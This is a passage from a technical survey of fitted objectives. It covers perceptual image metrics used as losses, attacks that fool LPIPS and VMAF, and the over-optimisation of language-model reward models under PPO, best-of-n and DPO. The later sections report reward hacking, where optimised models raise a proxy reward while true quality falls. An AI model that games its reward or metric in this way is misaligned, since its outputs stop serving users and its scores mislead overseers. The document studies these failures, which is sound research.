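DISTS and LPIPS both use a pretrained VGG network, which none of the other nine metrics do, and the study had no unfitted VGG distance for comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human judgements put these two metrics ahead. The fainter grid pattern in HiFiC is some evidence that the fitted weights help, but Mentzer and colleagues illustrated it with examples and didn't test it with raters.

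### User studies of codecs

In the compression task, Ding and colleagues limited the file size through the network's design and did not include a bitrate term in the loss. Mohammadi and Ascenso object that this severely affects the conclusions, since a practical codec has to learn where to use its bits. They trained one codec design on nine metrics, with a bitrate term in the loss, at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 bits per pixel. Then 120 online workers ranked the results for six photographs by comparing them in pairs.

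DISTS is the only metric that did well in both studies. MS-SSIM did much better than in the earlier experiment, winning on five of the six photographs at the middle file size, and even MSE was often a close second. At the smallest size, LPIPS caused ripples in a photograph of a building, while MS-SSIM gave a woman's skin unnatural colours and received only 8% of the votes for that photograph. The two studies may disagree about MS-SSIM because of the missing bit term, or because Mohammadi and Ascenso didn't show workers the original. With only six photographs, a couple of unusual ones could also change the ranking.

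Earlier user studies of MS-SSIM also had conflicting results. In the comparison described at the start, people preferred the conventional BPG format to codecs trained on MS-SSIM. *Perceptual Quality Study on Deep Learning based Image Compression* (2019) tested six codecs under controlled conditions and found that those trained on MS-SSIM were competitive with the best conventional codecs. At small file sizes, they also had advantages over codecs trained on PSNR.

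Adding LPIPS to an MS-SSIM loss seems to help. In *Deep Perceptual Compression*, Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha (2019) took one of the codecs that had lost to BPG and trained it on the sum of LPIPS and MS-SSIM. They also changed the decoder to avoid checkerboard patterns. They collected 28,600 forced choices between five codecs. On a standard set of photographs, the new version beat both codecs trained on MS-SSIM alone at every file size and was about level with BPG.

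The benefit depends on file size. Mohammadi, Wu and Ascenso (2024, *Fidelity-preserving Learning-Based Image Compression*) trained a codec on MSE and MS-SSIM, then fine-tuned a second version with LPIPS and an adversarial term added. Twenty people saw both versions beside the original and could answer that they had no preference. The second version received more than half the votes at 0.06 and 0.12 bits per pixel. At higher bitrates, most votes were for no preference: 58% at 0.5 bits per pixel and 75% at 0.75. The true no-preference shares are probably higher, because the researchers had already removed 99 of the 230 pairs for looking too similar, most of them at the larger sizes.

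More recent studies test finished codecs without swapping one metric for another in the loss. In the PICO study, codecs with adversarial or diffusion training generally did much better with viewers than codecs without it. *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression* (2025) examined JPEG AI, the new standard for neural image compression, and found that most metrics overestimated the quality of its images, including CVVDP, which agreed best with people overall. Even a metric that ranks images well can therefore overrate a neural codec relative to a conventional one.

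### A loss trained on a single photograph

A loss that mainly has to detect the faults a network produces may not need to predict quality ratings. Mustafa, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Training a Task-Specific Image Reconstruction Loss* with a loss that uses only one photograph and no human judgements.

They trained eight small discriminators, one for each scale, to tell patches of the photograph from patches of imperfect reconstructions of it. They added noise to the reconstructions for noise removal and JPEG damage for JPEG repair. They then froze the discriminators and used the squared difference between their activations for the output and for the photograph as the loss, as LPIPS does with a classifier's activations.

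The researchers compared this loss with seven others, including LPIPS and an unfitted VGG distance, on noise removal, JPEG repair and two super-resolution networks. For each, online workers made 1,400 choices, picking the image closer to the original. The new loss came first every time, though on one super-resolution network its lead over a mix of MS-SSIM and absolute error was negligible. On that network, about 95% of people would be expected to prefer images produced with the new loss to those produced with squared error.

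LPIPS and VGG gave acceptable results only with a squared pixel error added, as expected of many-to-one functions. The new loss did not need this term, but it is specialised to the type of distortion it was trained on. When Mustafa and colleagues used a loss trained on noise to repair JPEGs, the images looked clearly worse.

They also used each loss to predict ratings in an improved version of TID2013, and found little relation between how well a loss predicted ratings and how good the images from networks trained with it looked. This agrees with the table above, which came from different networks and different raters. Human judgements are still useful for evaluating the trained networks. The new loss scored better on PSNR and LPIPS in most comparisons, but the average gains were small, and only the workers' choices showed how much viewers noticed the difference. Both studies concern metrics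 that measure a distance to the original, so they don't directly show how a no-reference reward model behaves in training.

### The perception–distortion trade-off

Researchers might hope that a sufficiently well-fitted distance would make the adversarial term unnecessary. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this can't work in general. They distinguish distortion, which is the average distance to the original, from perceptual quality, which is how much the outputs look like real images regardless of the original. They measure the latter by how often the best possible observer could tell an output from a real image:

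$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

The total-variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ between the distribution of real images, $p_X$, and the distribution of outputs, $p_{\hat X}$, is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. An observer who succeeds half the time does no better than chance.

In an invented example, a compressed file does not record whether a pixel was dark (0) or bright (1), and 70% of the originals that compress to this file have a dark pixel there.

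| What the decoder does | Mean squared error | Best observer's success |
|---|---|---|
| Always outputs the average, 0.3 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Always outputs dark | 0.30 | 65% |
| Picks dark 70% of the time, at random | 0.42 | 50% |

Predicting the average minimises squared error, but the average here is a grey that never occurs in real images. A distance fitted to people's judgements could rule out grey by placing it far from both dark and bright. If a pixel is dark 70% of the time and bright 30% of the time, and the distance between dark and bright is $d$, always choosing dark gives an average loss of $0.3d$, while choosing at random in those proportions gives $0.42d$. The loss is therefore lowest when the decoder outputs dark every time, and bright pixels disappear from the decoded images.

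Changing the distance can't fix this. The expected distance of a random choice is an average over its options, so it can't be lower than that of the best single option. Minimising any distance therefore favours one fixed answer per file, or at best makes a fixed answer and a random choice equally good, even though different originals can produce the same file.

Taken together, the fixed outputs for different files could still match the statistics of real images by chance. Blau and Michaeli's first theorem shows that if the original can't be recovered exactly and the best output is unique, an arbitrarily small change in those statistics can break the match. Many-to-one feature distances can have several equally good outputs, and a second theorem covers this case. It shows that at least one of the optimal solutions has the wrong statistics, and the distance doesn't steer training away from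 it. Both theorems hold regardless of how well the distance agrees with human judgements.

*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) uses this as a strong argument against relying on distances alone. The adversarial term adds a discriminator that learns to detect how the decoded pictures, as a group, differ from real ones. When Mentzer and colleagues increased the adversarial term's weight, HiFiC's pictures matched real ones more closely as a group by one measure, but the combined MSE and LPIPS distance got worse.

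The theorems don't rule out convincing single pictures. If a decoder always outputs dark pixels, no single output looks wrong, and the missing bright pixels are noticeable only across many outputs. In an experiment by Blau and Michaeli, about one in eleven small pictures was blank and the rest showed handwritten digits. As they added more noise, restoring the most probable picture gave more and more blanks, each of them a valid image. Training on a well-fitted distance may therefore still produce convincing individual photographs, and the networks trained on DISTS and LPIPS did generate plausible texture without an adversarial term. The theorems also don't specify how large the mismatch must be for a particular distance. HiFiC's results suggest that LPIPS conflicts with realism less than MSE does.

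*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) explains that perfect realism requires exactly twice the minimum squared error if the encoder and decoder share no random numbers. This matches the invented example, where the errors are 0.42 and 0.21, and amounts to a loss of about 3 decibels in PSNR. The encoder doesn't have to change, because a decoder can reach perfect realism by picking at random among the originals that fit the file, in proportion to their probability. Mixing its output with the lowest-error picture gives the best compromises between realism and error. A larger file reduces both the minimum error and the error added by perfect realism, which fits the finding that viewers mostly had no preference at high bit rates.

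The KL penalty keeps a language model from collapsing in a similar way onto its top-scoring answers. Like the adversarial term, it compares distributions. A codec's discriminator compares the codec's pictures with real photographs, while the KL penalty compares the model's answers with those of the starting model, so it preserves the starting model's faults as well as its variety.

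## Attacks on fitted objectives and gaming in practice

Training networks on a metric exposes its faults slowly, because every test needs a trained network and a round of human judgements. Researchers can find faults faster by searching directly for images that the metric misjudges.

### Setting one metric against another

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compares two metrics on images created by an optimiser instead of a preset collection. The optimiser holds one metric's score constant and produces two images, one that maximises the second metric's score and one that minimises it. People then compare the images. If they easily see that one is better, the first metric is wrong, because it scored them the same. The test is then repeated with the metrics' roles swapped.

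Wang and Simoncelli explain the idea with a bright square on a darker background. In one model, the square's contrast is the difference in brightness, and in another it is that difference divided by the background's brightness. With invented numbers, a square of 20 on a background of 10 and a square of 110 on 100 both have a difference of 10, but their ratios are 1 and 0.1. If people see much more contrast in the first square, the difference model fails. Squares of 20 on 10 and 200 on 100 test the ratio model in the same way.

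They used the method to compare MSE with SSIM. Starting from a photograph with added noise, the optimiser changed the pixels in whatever direction raised SSIM fastest without changing MSE. It also searched for the lowest SSIM at that MSE, and for the lowest and highest MSE at a fixed SSIM. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 such pairs beside the originals. When the starting noise was faint, they could only guess. With more noise, all five clearly saw which of two images with equal MSE was better. Pairs with equal SSIM were harder to judge, and people disagreed about them, so SSIM did better in the comparison.

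A pair that people can't tell apart proves little in this test, because the optimiser may have got stuck before reaching the real extreme.

### The most and least visible changes

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, compared models by their sensitivity to small changes. Let $f(x)$ be a model's internal responses to an image $x$. Adding a small change $u$ moves the responses by a squared distance of about

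$$u^{T}J\,u,\qquad J=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

Among all changes of a given size, the model responds most to the one along the eigenvector of $J$ with the largest eigenvalue and least to the one along the eigenvector with the smallest. These two changes are called the eigen-distortions. The hypothetical metric from the last section, which describes two pixels only by the difference between them, has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of 2 corresponds to brightening one pixel while darkening the other by the same amount, and the eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to brightening both equally. The metric therefore predicts that nobody can see a change in overall brightness, which is easy to refute.

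Berardino and colleagues fitted several models to the ratings in TID2008, the predecessor of TID2013, and computed eigen-distortions for six photographs. Nineteen viewers saw each original and its distorted copy for one second each and picked the distorted one. The researchers measured how strong each distortion had to be for viewers to succeed 75% of the time. For a better model, the distortion it predicts to be least visible should need to be made stronger relative to the one it predicts to be most visible.

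Three models predicted held-out ratings almost equally well. A convolutional network with 436,908 parameters correlated 0.86 with the ratings, a weighted version of VGG 0.84, and a 12-parameter model of early human vision 0.82. On the eigen-distortions, the 12-parameter model predicted viewers' responses much better than either network. A reduced version of it also beat both networks, though it correlated only 0.74 with the ratings. The two fitted networks did slightly worse on the eigen-distortions than the early layers of an unfitted VGG.

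Berardino and colleagues credit the structure they built into the small model, which adjusts its responses to local brightness and contrast as the eye does. Having few fitted parameters can't be the whole explanation, because the weighted VGG had only 13. Its fixed filters were learned for object recognition, and fitting the weights couldn't remove the filters' odd sensitivities.

The test covers only the two extremes. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that it can't distinguish two models whose extremes are similar, however much they differ in between.

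### Attacks on LPIPS

LPIPS is much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, found that the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue averaged about 112 million on 64-pixel images. Because the distance grows with the square of the change, a change in the least sensitive direction has to be roughly 10,000 times as large as one in the most sensitive direction to produce the same distance.

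Two attacks exploited weaknesses in LPIPS. The first moved an image's pixels towards a different photograph while keeping its LPIPS distance from the source photograph as small as that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked very different from the source. The second raised the LPIPS distance as far as possible while allowing only a tiny pixel error. With the VGG version, nearly invisible changes produced a distance 3.1 times the average between unrelated photographs in the dataset.

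Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how often such changes reverse a metric's ranking of two patches. They took the 12,227 BAPPS test cases in which all five raters chose the same patch, and altered that patch until the metric ranked the other one higher. One attack adjusted every pixel in repeated small steps that worsened the patch's score, changing each pixel by at most about 4 brightness levels out of 255. Another changed a single pixel. The flip rates below cover only cases that the metric originally ranked correctly.

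| Metric | Correct before the attack | Flipped by small changes everywhere | Flipped by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM, a network fitted to ratings | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS predicts human judgements much better than pixel error does, but it is far easier to fool. DISTS is also a fitted metric, yet it resisted the first attack better than any other metric in the table. On larger, 256-pixel images from the PieAPP test set, the same attack flipped 3.7% of DISTS's correct rankings and 73.3% of AlexNet LPIPS's. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible and didn't test this with viewers, so some of the single-pixel changes may have been noticeable.

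An attacker can fool a metric without having access to it. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 images that fooled AlexNet LPIPS by slightly warping the picture, then tested other metrics on the same images. The images flipped between 2% and 31% of the other metrics' correct choices. PIM, which was trained on neighbouring video frames, was the most vulnerable.

### Two defences and their cost

E-LPIPS, the defence by Kettunen and colleagues, applies the same random transformation to both images before measuring the distance, and averages over many transformations. These include shifts, flips, swapped colour channels, dimming and shrinking. A pattern that fools the network in one version of the image usually fails in the others. E-LPIPS also compares features from more layers and randomly switches off a few activations. Together, these changes cut the pixel distance that the first attack could achieve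 to about a fifth, even though the attacker knew about the defence.

This did not reduce E-LPIPS's agreement with people's choices on BAPPS, which was 69.2%, against 68.7% for the VGG version of LPIPS on which it builds. But E-LPIPS was less robust than VGG LPIPS to the warped images that Ghildyal and Liu had made to fool AlexNet LPIPS. The images flipped 21% of E-LPIPS's correct choices and only 6% of those of VGG LPIPS.

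Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, used adversarial training instead. They kept the AlexNet filters fixed. While fitting the channel weights, they altered one patch in each pair to make the current prediction as wrong as possible, then adjusted the weights to predict people's choice despite the change. They trained one version against changes limited at each pixel and another against changes limited in total size. The table shows their results, averaged over the six BAPPS test sets, under an attack that changes one patch by up to 8 levels per pixel.

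| Metric | Ordinary agreement | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% |
| R-LPIPS, per-pixel limit | 69.2% | 62.4% |
| R-LPIPS, limit on total change | 69.8% | 61.3% |

The defence recovers at most a quarter of the loss. It reduces agreement only slightly on average, but almost all of the reduction is on traditional distortions such as blur and noise, where agreement dropped from 74.6% to 70.9% for the version with the per-pixel limit.

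### Sharpening and Netflix's VMAF

VMAF (Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion) is Netflix's full-reference score for video. Bampis, Li and colleagues call it a de facto standard for evaluating and optimising video encoding in *VMAF v1* (2026). It combines a few hand-designed measurements using a regression that Netflix fitted to viewers' average opinion ratings rather than to pairwise choices. The score normally runs from 0 to 100.

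One of those measurements is VIF, which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. At a single location, it amounts to

$$\frac{\log_2\!\big(1+g^2S/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_N^2)\big)}{\log_2\!\big(1+S/\sigma_N^2\big)}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the original's local detail, $\sigma_V^2$ is the noise that processing added, and $\sigma_N^2$ stands for noise in the viewer's own vision. The gain $g$ is the factor by which processing scaled the detail. Compression usually weakens detail, so $g$ is below 1. Sharpening or raising the contrast can push it above 1, and then the processed video can score higher than a perfect copy. If $S=15$, $\sigma_N^2=1$ and the contrast rises by half without added noise, the result is 1.28.

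Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, showed that adjusting a video's contrast before compression could raise its VMAF score and so distort comparisons of encoders. For one video, VMAF rose from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. They tested only four videos and didn't ask viewers to judge the results.

Google then added a setting to libaom, its encoder for the AV1 video format, that preprocesses video to raise its VMAF score. In tests by the setting's developers, preprocessing cut the bit rate by 37.9% at the same VMAF score, while allocating bits differently cut it by 4.7%.

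Netflix responded with a "no enhancement gain" version, VMAF NEG, which caps $g$ at 1 and limits another measurement of detail in a similar way. A Netflix memo, *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (Li, 2020), compares the two versions on a frame from a test video, without the usual cut-off of scores at 100.

| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
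| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast raised by histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom's VMAF setting | 104.8 | 87.7 |

The cap reverses the order of the two compressed frames. It barely changed VMAF's correlation with viewers' ratings on two standard datasets, though the only distortions in these datasets were compression and scaling.

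Sharpening can make a picture look better, so a higher score can sometimes be deserved. In *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021) tuned standard filters on 618 videos and raised VMAF by up to 218.8%, with a median gain of 50.2% for the most effective filter. To check whether processing made videos look better, they asked 114 people to compare versions of six videos. In direct comparisons, people chose the untouched original 58.3% of the time, although processing had raised VMAF by an average of 46%.

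Viewers ranked the filters very differently even when VMAF rose by similar amounts. A tone-mapping filter raised the score by 37 points on average, and viewers ranked its output highest, above the originals. Sharpening combined with a brightness adjustment raised it by 35 points, but viewers ranked its output last.

The combination that viewers liked least also inflated VMAF NEG by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%, with gains above 5% in 15 of 22 videos. A likely reason is that compression lowers $g$ below 1, so sharpening beforehand can raise it again without reaching the cap. Siniukov and colleagues didn't run a separate viewer test for videos tuned to NEG.

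The cap is now on by default in Netflix's June 2026 release of VMAF, according to thenote.app's *VMAF v1*. Encoder developers still tune for the score. StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* reports that SVT-AV1, another AV1 encoder, has added a mode that sharpens each frame to raise its VMAF score without computing it.

VMAF NEG can still be a good measure of quality for other systems. Streaming Learning Center reports that in a study of images from the neural codec JPEG AI, it had a rank correlation of 0.963 with viewers' judgements, the highest of any metric tested.

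### Does ordinary training reach these images?

Someone who trains with LPIPS could reply that worst-case images matter little, because ordinary training never produces them. An attacker can set every pixel of one image freely, but a network has to produce all its images with the same weights.

The training evidence partly supports this. LPIPS is easy to fool, yet it came first or second as a loss in three of the four tasks described in the last section. Kettunen and colleagues trained networks for noise removal and super-resolution with both LPIPS and E-LPIPS. E-LPIPS gave only somewhat better results, so resistance to attack does not seem decisive. However, LPIPS training settled into strange local minima with some network designs, which never happened with E-LPIPS.

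Most of the flips that Ghildyal and Liu counted come from making a good image score badly. That is a problem for grading images or detecting copies, but training a network to lower LPIPS does not push it toward such images. The danger in training is a bad image with a low distance, as in the first attack by Kettunen and colleagues. That attack needed a second photograph to pull the image away from the source. Noise removal has no such pull, but a codec does, because its bit-rate term rewards any change that saves bits without raising the distance. Codecs may therefore be more exposed than the networks in that experiment, although a pixel-error term in the loss limits how far their output can move from the source.

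For some metrics, the reply fails because misjudged images are easy to find. In the recovery test, plain gradient descent on PieAPP made a compressed photograph look worse, with no attacker involved. Ma et al., in *Group MAD Competition*, choose the most revealing pairs from 94,880 distorted copies of ordinary photographs rather than synthesising images, so nobody can dismiss a failure there as the product of an unrealistic search. Standard filters with a few adjustable settings were enough to inflate VMAF scores, and encoder developers built the sharpening into their software.

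## Over-optimisation of language-model reward models

Raising a reward model's score too far leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. OpenAI measured this effect in 2020 while training language models to summarise Reddit posts.

### Training summarisers harder and harder

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fitted a reward model to people's choices between summaries, then used PPO to train a language model to score higher on it. Moderate optimisation worked very well. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate the posters' summaries.

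They also trained a series of summarisers with different KL penalties, so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers compared each summariser's output with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation increased the labellers' preference for the model's summaries. With further optimisation, their preference fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until the two were negatively correlated and summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

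Having a reference text doesn't prevent over-optimisation. ROUGE, an older score, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, so it is this field's closest equivalent to a full-reference metric. When Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with their reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, or chance level, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. On the latter, the reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

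### A gold reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve precisely takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and whichever answer it scored higher was labelled as preferred. They fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

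They optimised using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ needs no further training, and its KL divergence from the original model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$.

For small changes to a model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, as the distance travelled. With the starting model's average gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

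$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how fast it wears off. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement-learning formula implies an infinitely steep rise at $d=0$, and they say it probably fails there.

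One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-$n$ kept when it used a small proxy with 12 million parameters.

| $n$ | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
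| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer appeared early, but the proxy then replaced it with worse ones. However, the gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge. A gold model makes over-optimisation cheap to measure, but it is only a stand-in for people, and its mistakes are treated as correct. The summary experiment is therefore important because it found the same rise and fall with human labellers.

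Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat x$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy score, but it never falls. It can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the answers move away from the ones the proxy was fitted to. Gao and colleagues think $\beta$ mostly measures this worsening.

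### Where the curves peak

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the values in this example are invented. In every row $\alpha=1$, and for each method $\beta$ is one fifth lower in the second row than in the first.

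| Method | $\beta$ | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 ($n\approx150$) | 1.00 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.3 ($n\approx1{,}400$) | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 |

A modest improvement in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way, especially for reinforcement learning. Under these formulas, the optimised model becomes worse than the one it started from once its KL divergence exceeds four times the peak's value for best-of-$n$, or $e^2$ (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning.

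The KL divergences of the two methods aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same gold reward, because many changes to a model add to the divergence without affecting quality. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, so a larger reward model moved the peak as the last two rows of the table show. The size of the language model being trained mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

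More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data improved the results, but going through the same data four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of data, and nobody proposed one until four years later.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the task as picking the best of many random draws. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain can't exceed

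$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, so returns diminish quickly. If one answer in a hundred is relevant, the ceiling is 2.9 standard deviations with 3,000 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000. The formula also suggests optimising until $K$ is roughly $\log(pM)$, so a hundred times more data justifies only about 4.6 more units of KL.

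To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the highest gold reward closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2=0.992$), but $\log M$ fitted nearly as well (0.990). With larger proxies, the square-root form fitted better by a wider margin. They tested best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning or for human raters.

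Developers can also collect new judgements as the model changes. If a distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of $\beta d\log k$. In the table's third row, four rounds would raise the reward from 1.36 to 3.24. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. These assumptions can't all hold for very large $k$, because the predicted reward would grow without limit. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect fresh judgements to help.

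### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisers of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. For all three methods, the share of wins rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose limit on the divergence, the models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

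The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted them about equally well. The humps are therefore weak evidence for any particular formula, though they are solid evidence of over-optimisation. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the largest IPO model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or none.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the gap in the loss described earlier, which allows probability to move to answers that nobody compared. They trained a small network on an artificial task with a single preference between two sequences. With all three methods, the network ended up giving substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. In the summary experiments, quality first improved as the probability of the preferred answers fell, and declined only later, so a fall in that probability isn't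 a warning sign on its own.

### Accuracy on benchmarks and quality after training

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answer pairs with known preferences. In the image experiments, metrics that predicted ratings well often made poor losses. The evidence on reward models suggests a similar gap between benchmark accuracy and usefulness as an optimisation target, with some qualifications.

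Rafailov and colleagues found that for DPO and SLiC, how accurately a trained model's implicit reward ranked held-out pairs had almost no relation to how good its summaries were. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better at both.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied separate judges and cited three earlier papers that had found benchmark accuracy to be a poor guide. Their judges are language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some answer at once, while "thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the training labels and the final ratings. During training, the story-writing model produced two new stories for each prompt, a smaller judge chose between them, and DPO updated the model using that choice.

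At every size, thinking judges were more accurate than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. More training could also make a judge less useful. One thinking judge produced a better writing model when it was partway through its training and 79.2% accurate than it did later, when it was 82.3% accurate.

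These results do not establish that thinking judges are bad for training. Like the judges that won, the gold judge answers at once and comes from the same model family, so it may share their quirks. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the side that had won under the gold judge in only 42 of 80 cases. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated stories on that side began with the same line.

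Large differences in accuracy did matter. Training a mid-sized thinking judge raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, and the writer trained with the improved judge reached a higher peak than the one trained with the unimproved judge. But that writer's rating then fell from 803 to 501, below the other writer's 542 at the same point. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. Accuracy therefore seems much more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing between good ones.

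### Why the spread of rewards matters

Accuracy measures only the order of the rewards, but the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the KL-penalised optimum also depends on the gaps between them. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty again. When the penalty is strong, the average true quality $g$ changes by about

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(r,g)}{\beta}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_g}{\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and true quality over the model's answers to a prompt, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ are their standard deviations. Better accuracy usually raises $\rho$, but if $\sigma_r$ is close to zero, the model hardly changes.

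In an example with three equally likely answers, the true qualities are 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which is the right order. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. With $\beta=1$, optimising against the first model raises average quality from 1 to 1.07, and optimising against the second raises it to 1.15.

Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 lets the first reward model reach 1.58, but the same $\beta$ has to serve every prompt, and a reward model may give answers very different rewards on some prompts and nearly equal rewards on others. Some algorithms divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which evens out the scale but also magnifies noise where the real differences are tiny. The spread also depends on the language model, because only the answers it produces count. The same reward model can therefore work well for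 training one language model and badly for another, which a benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't detect.

### KL penalties and ensembles

The KL penalty seems to have much the same effect as stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, but training with the penalty settled earlier. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

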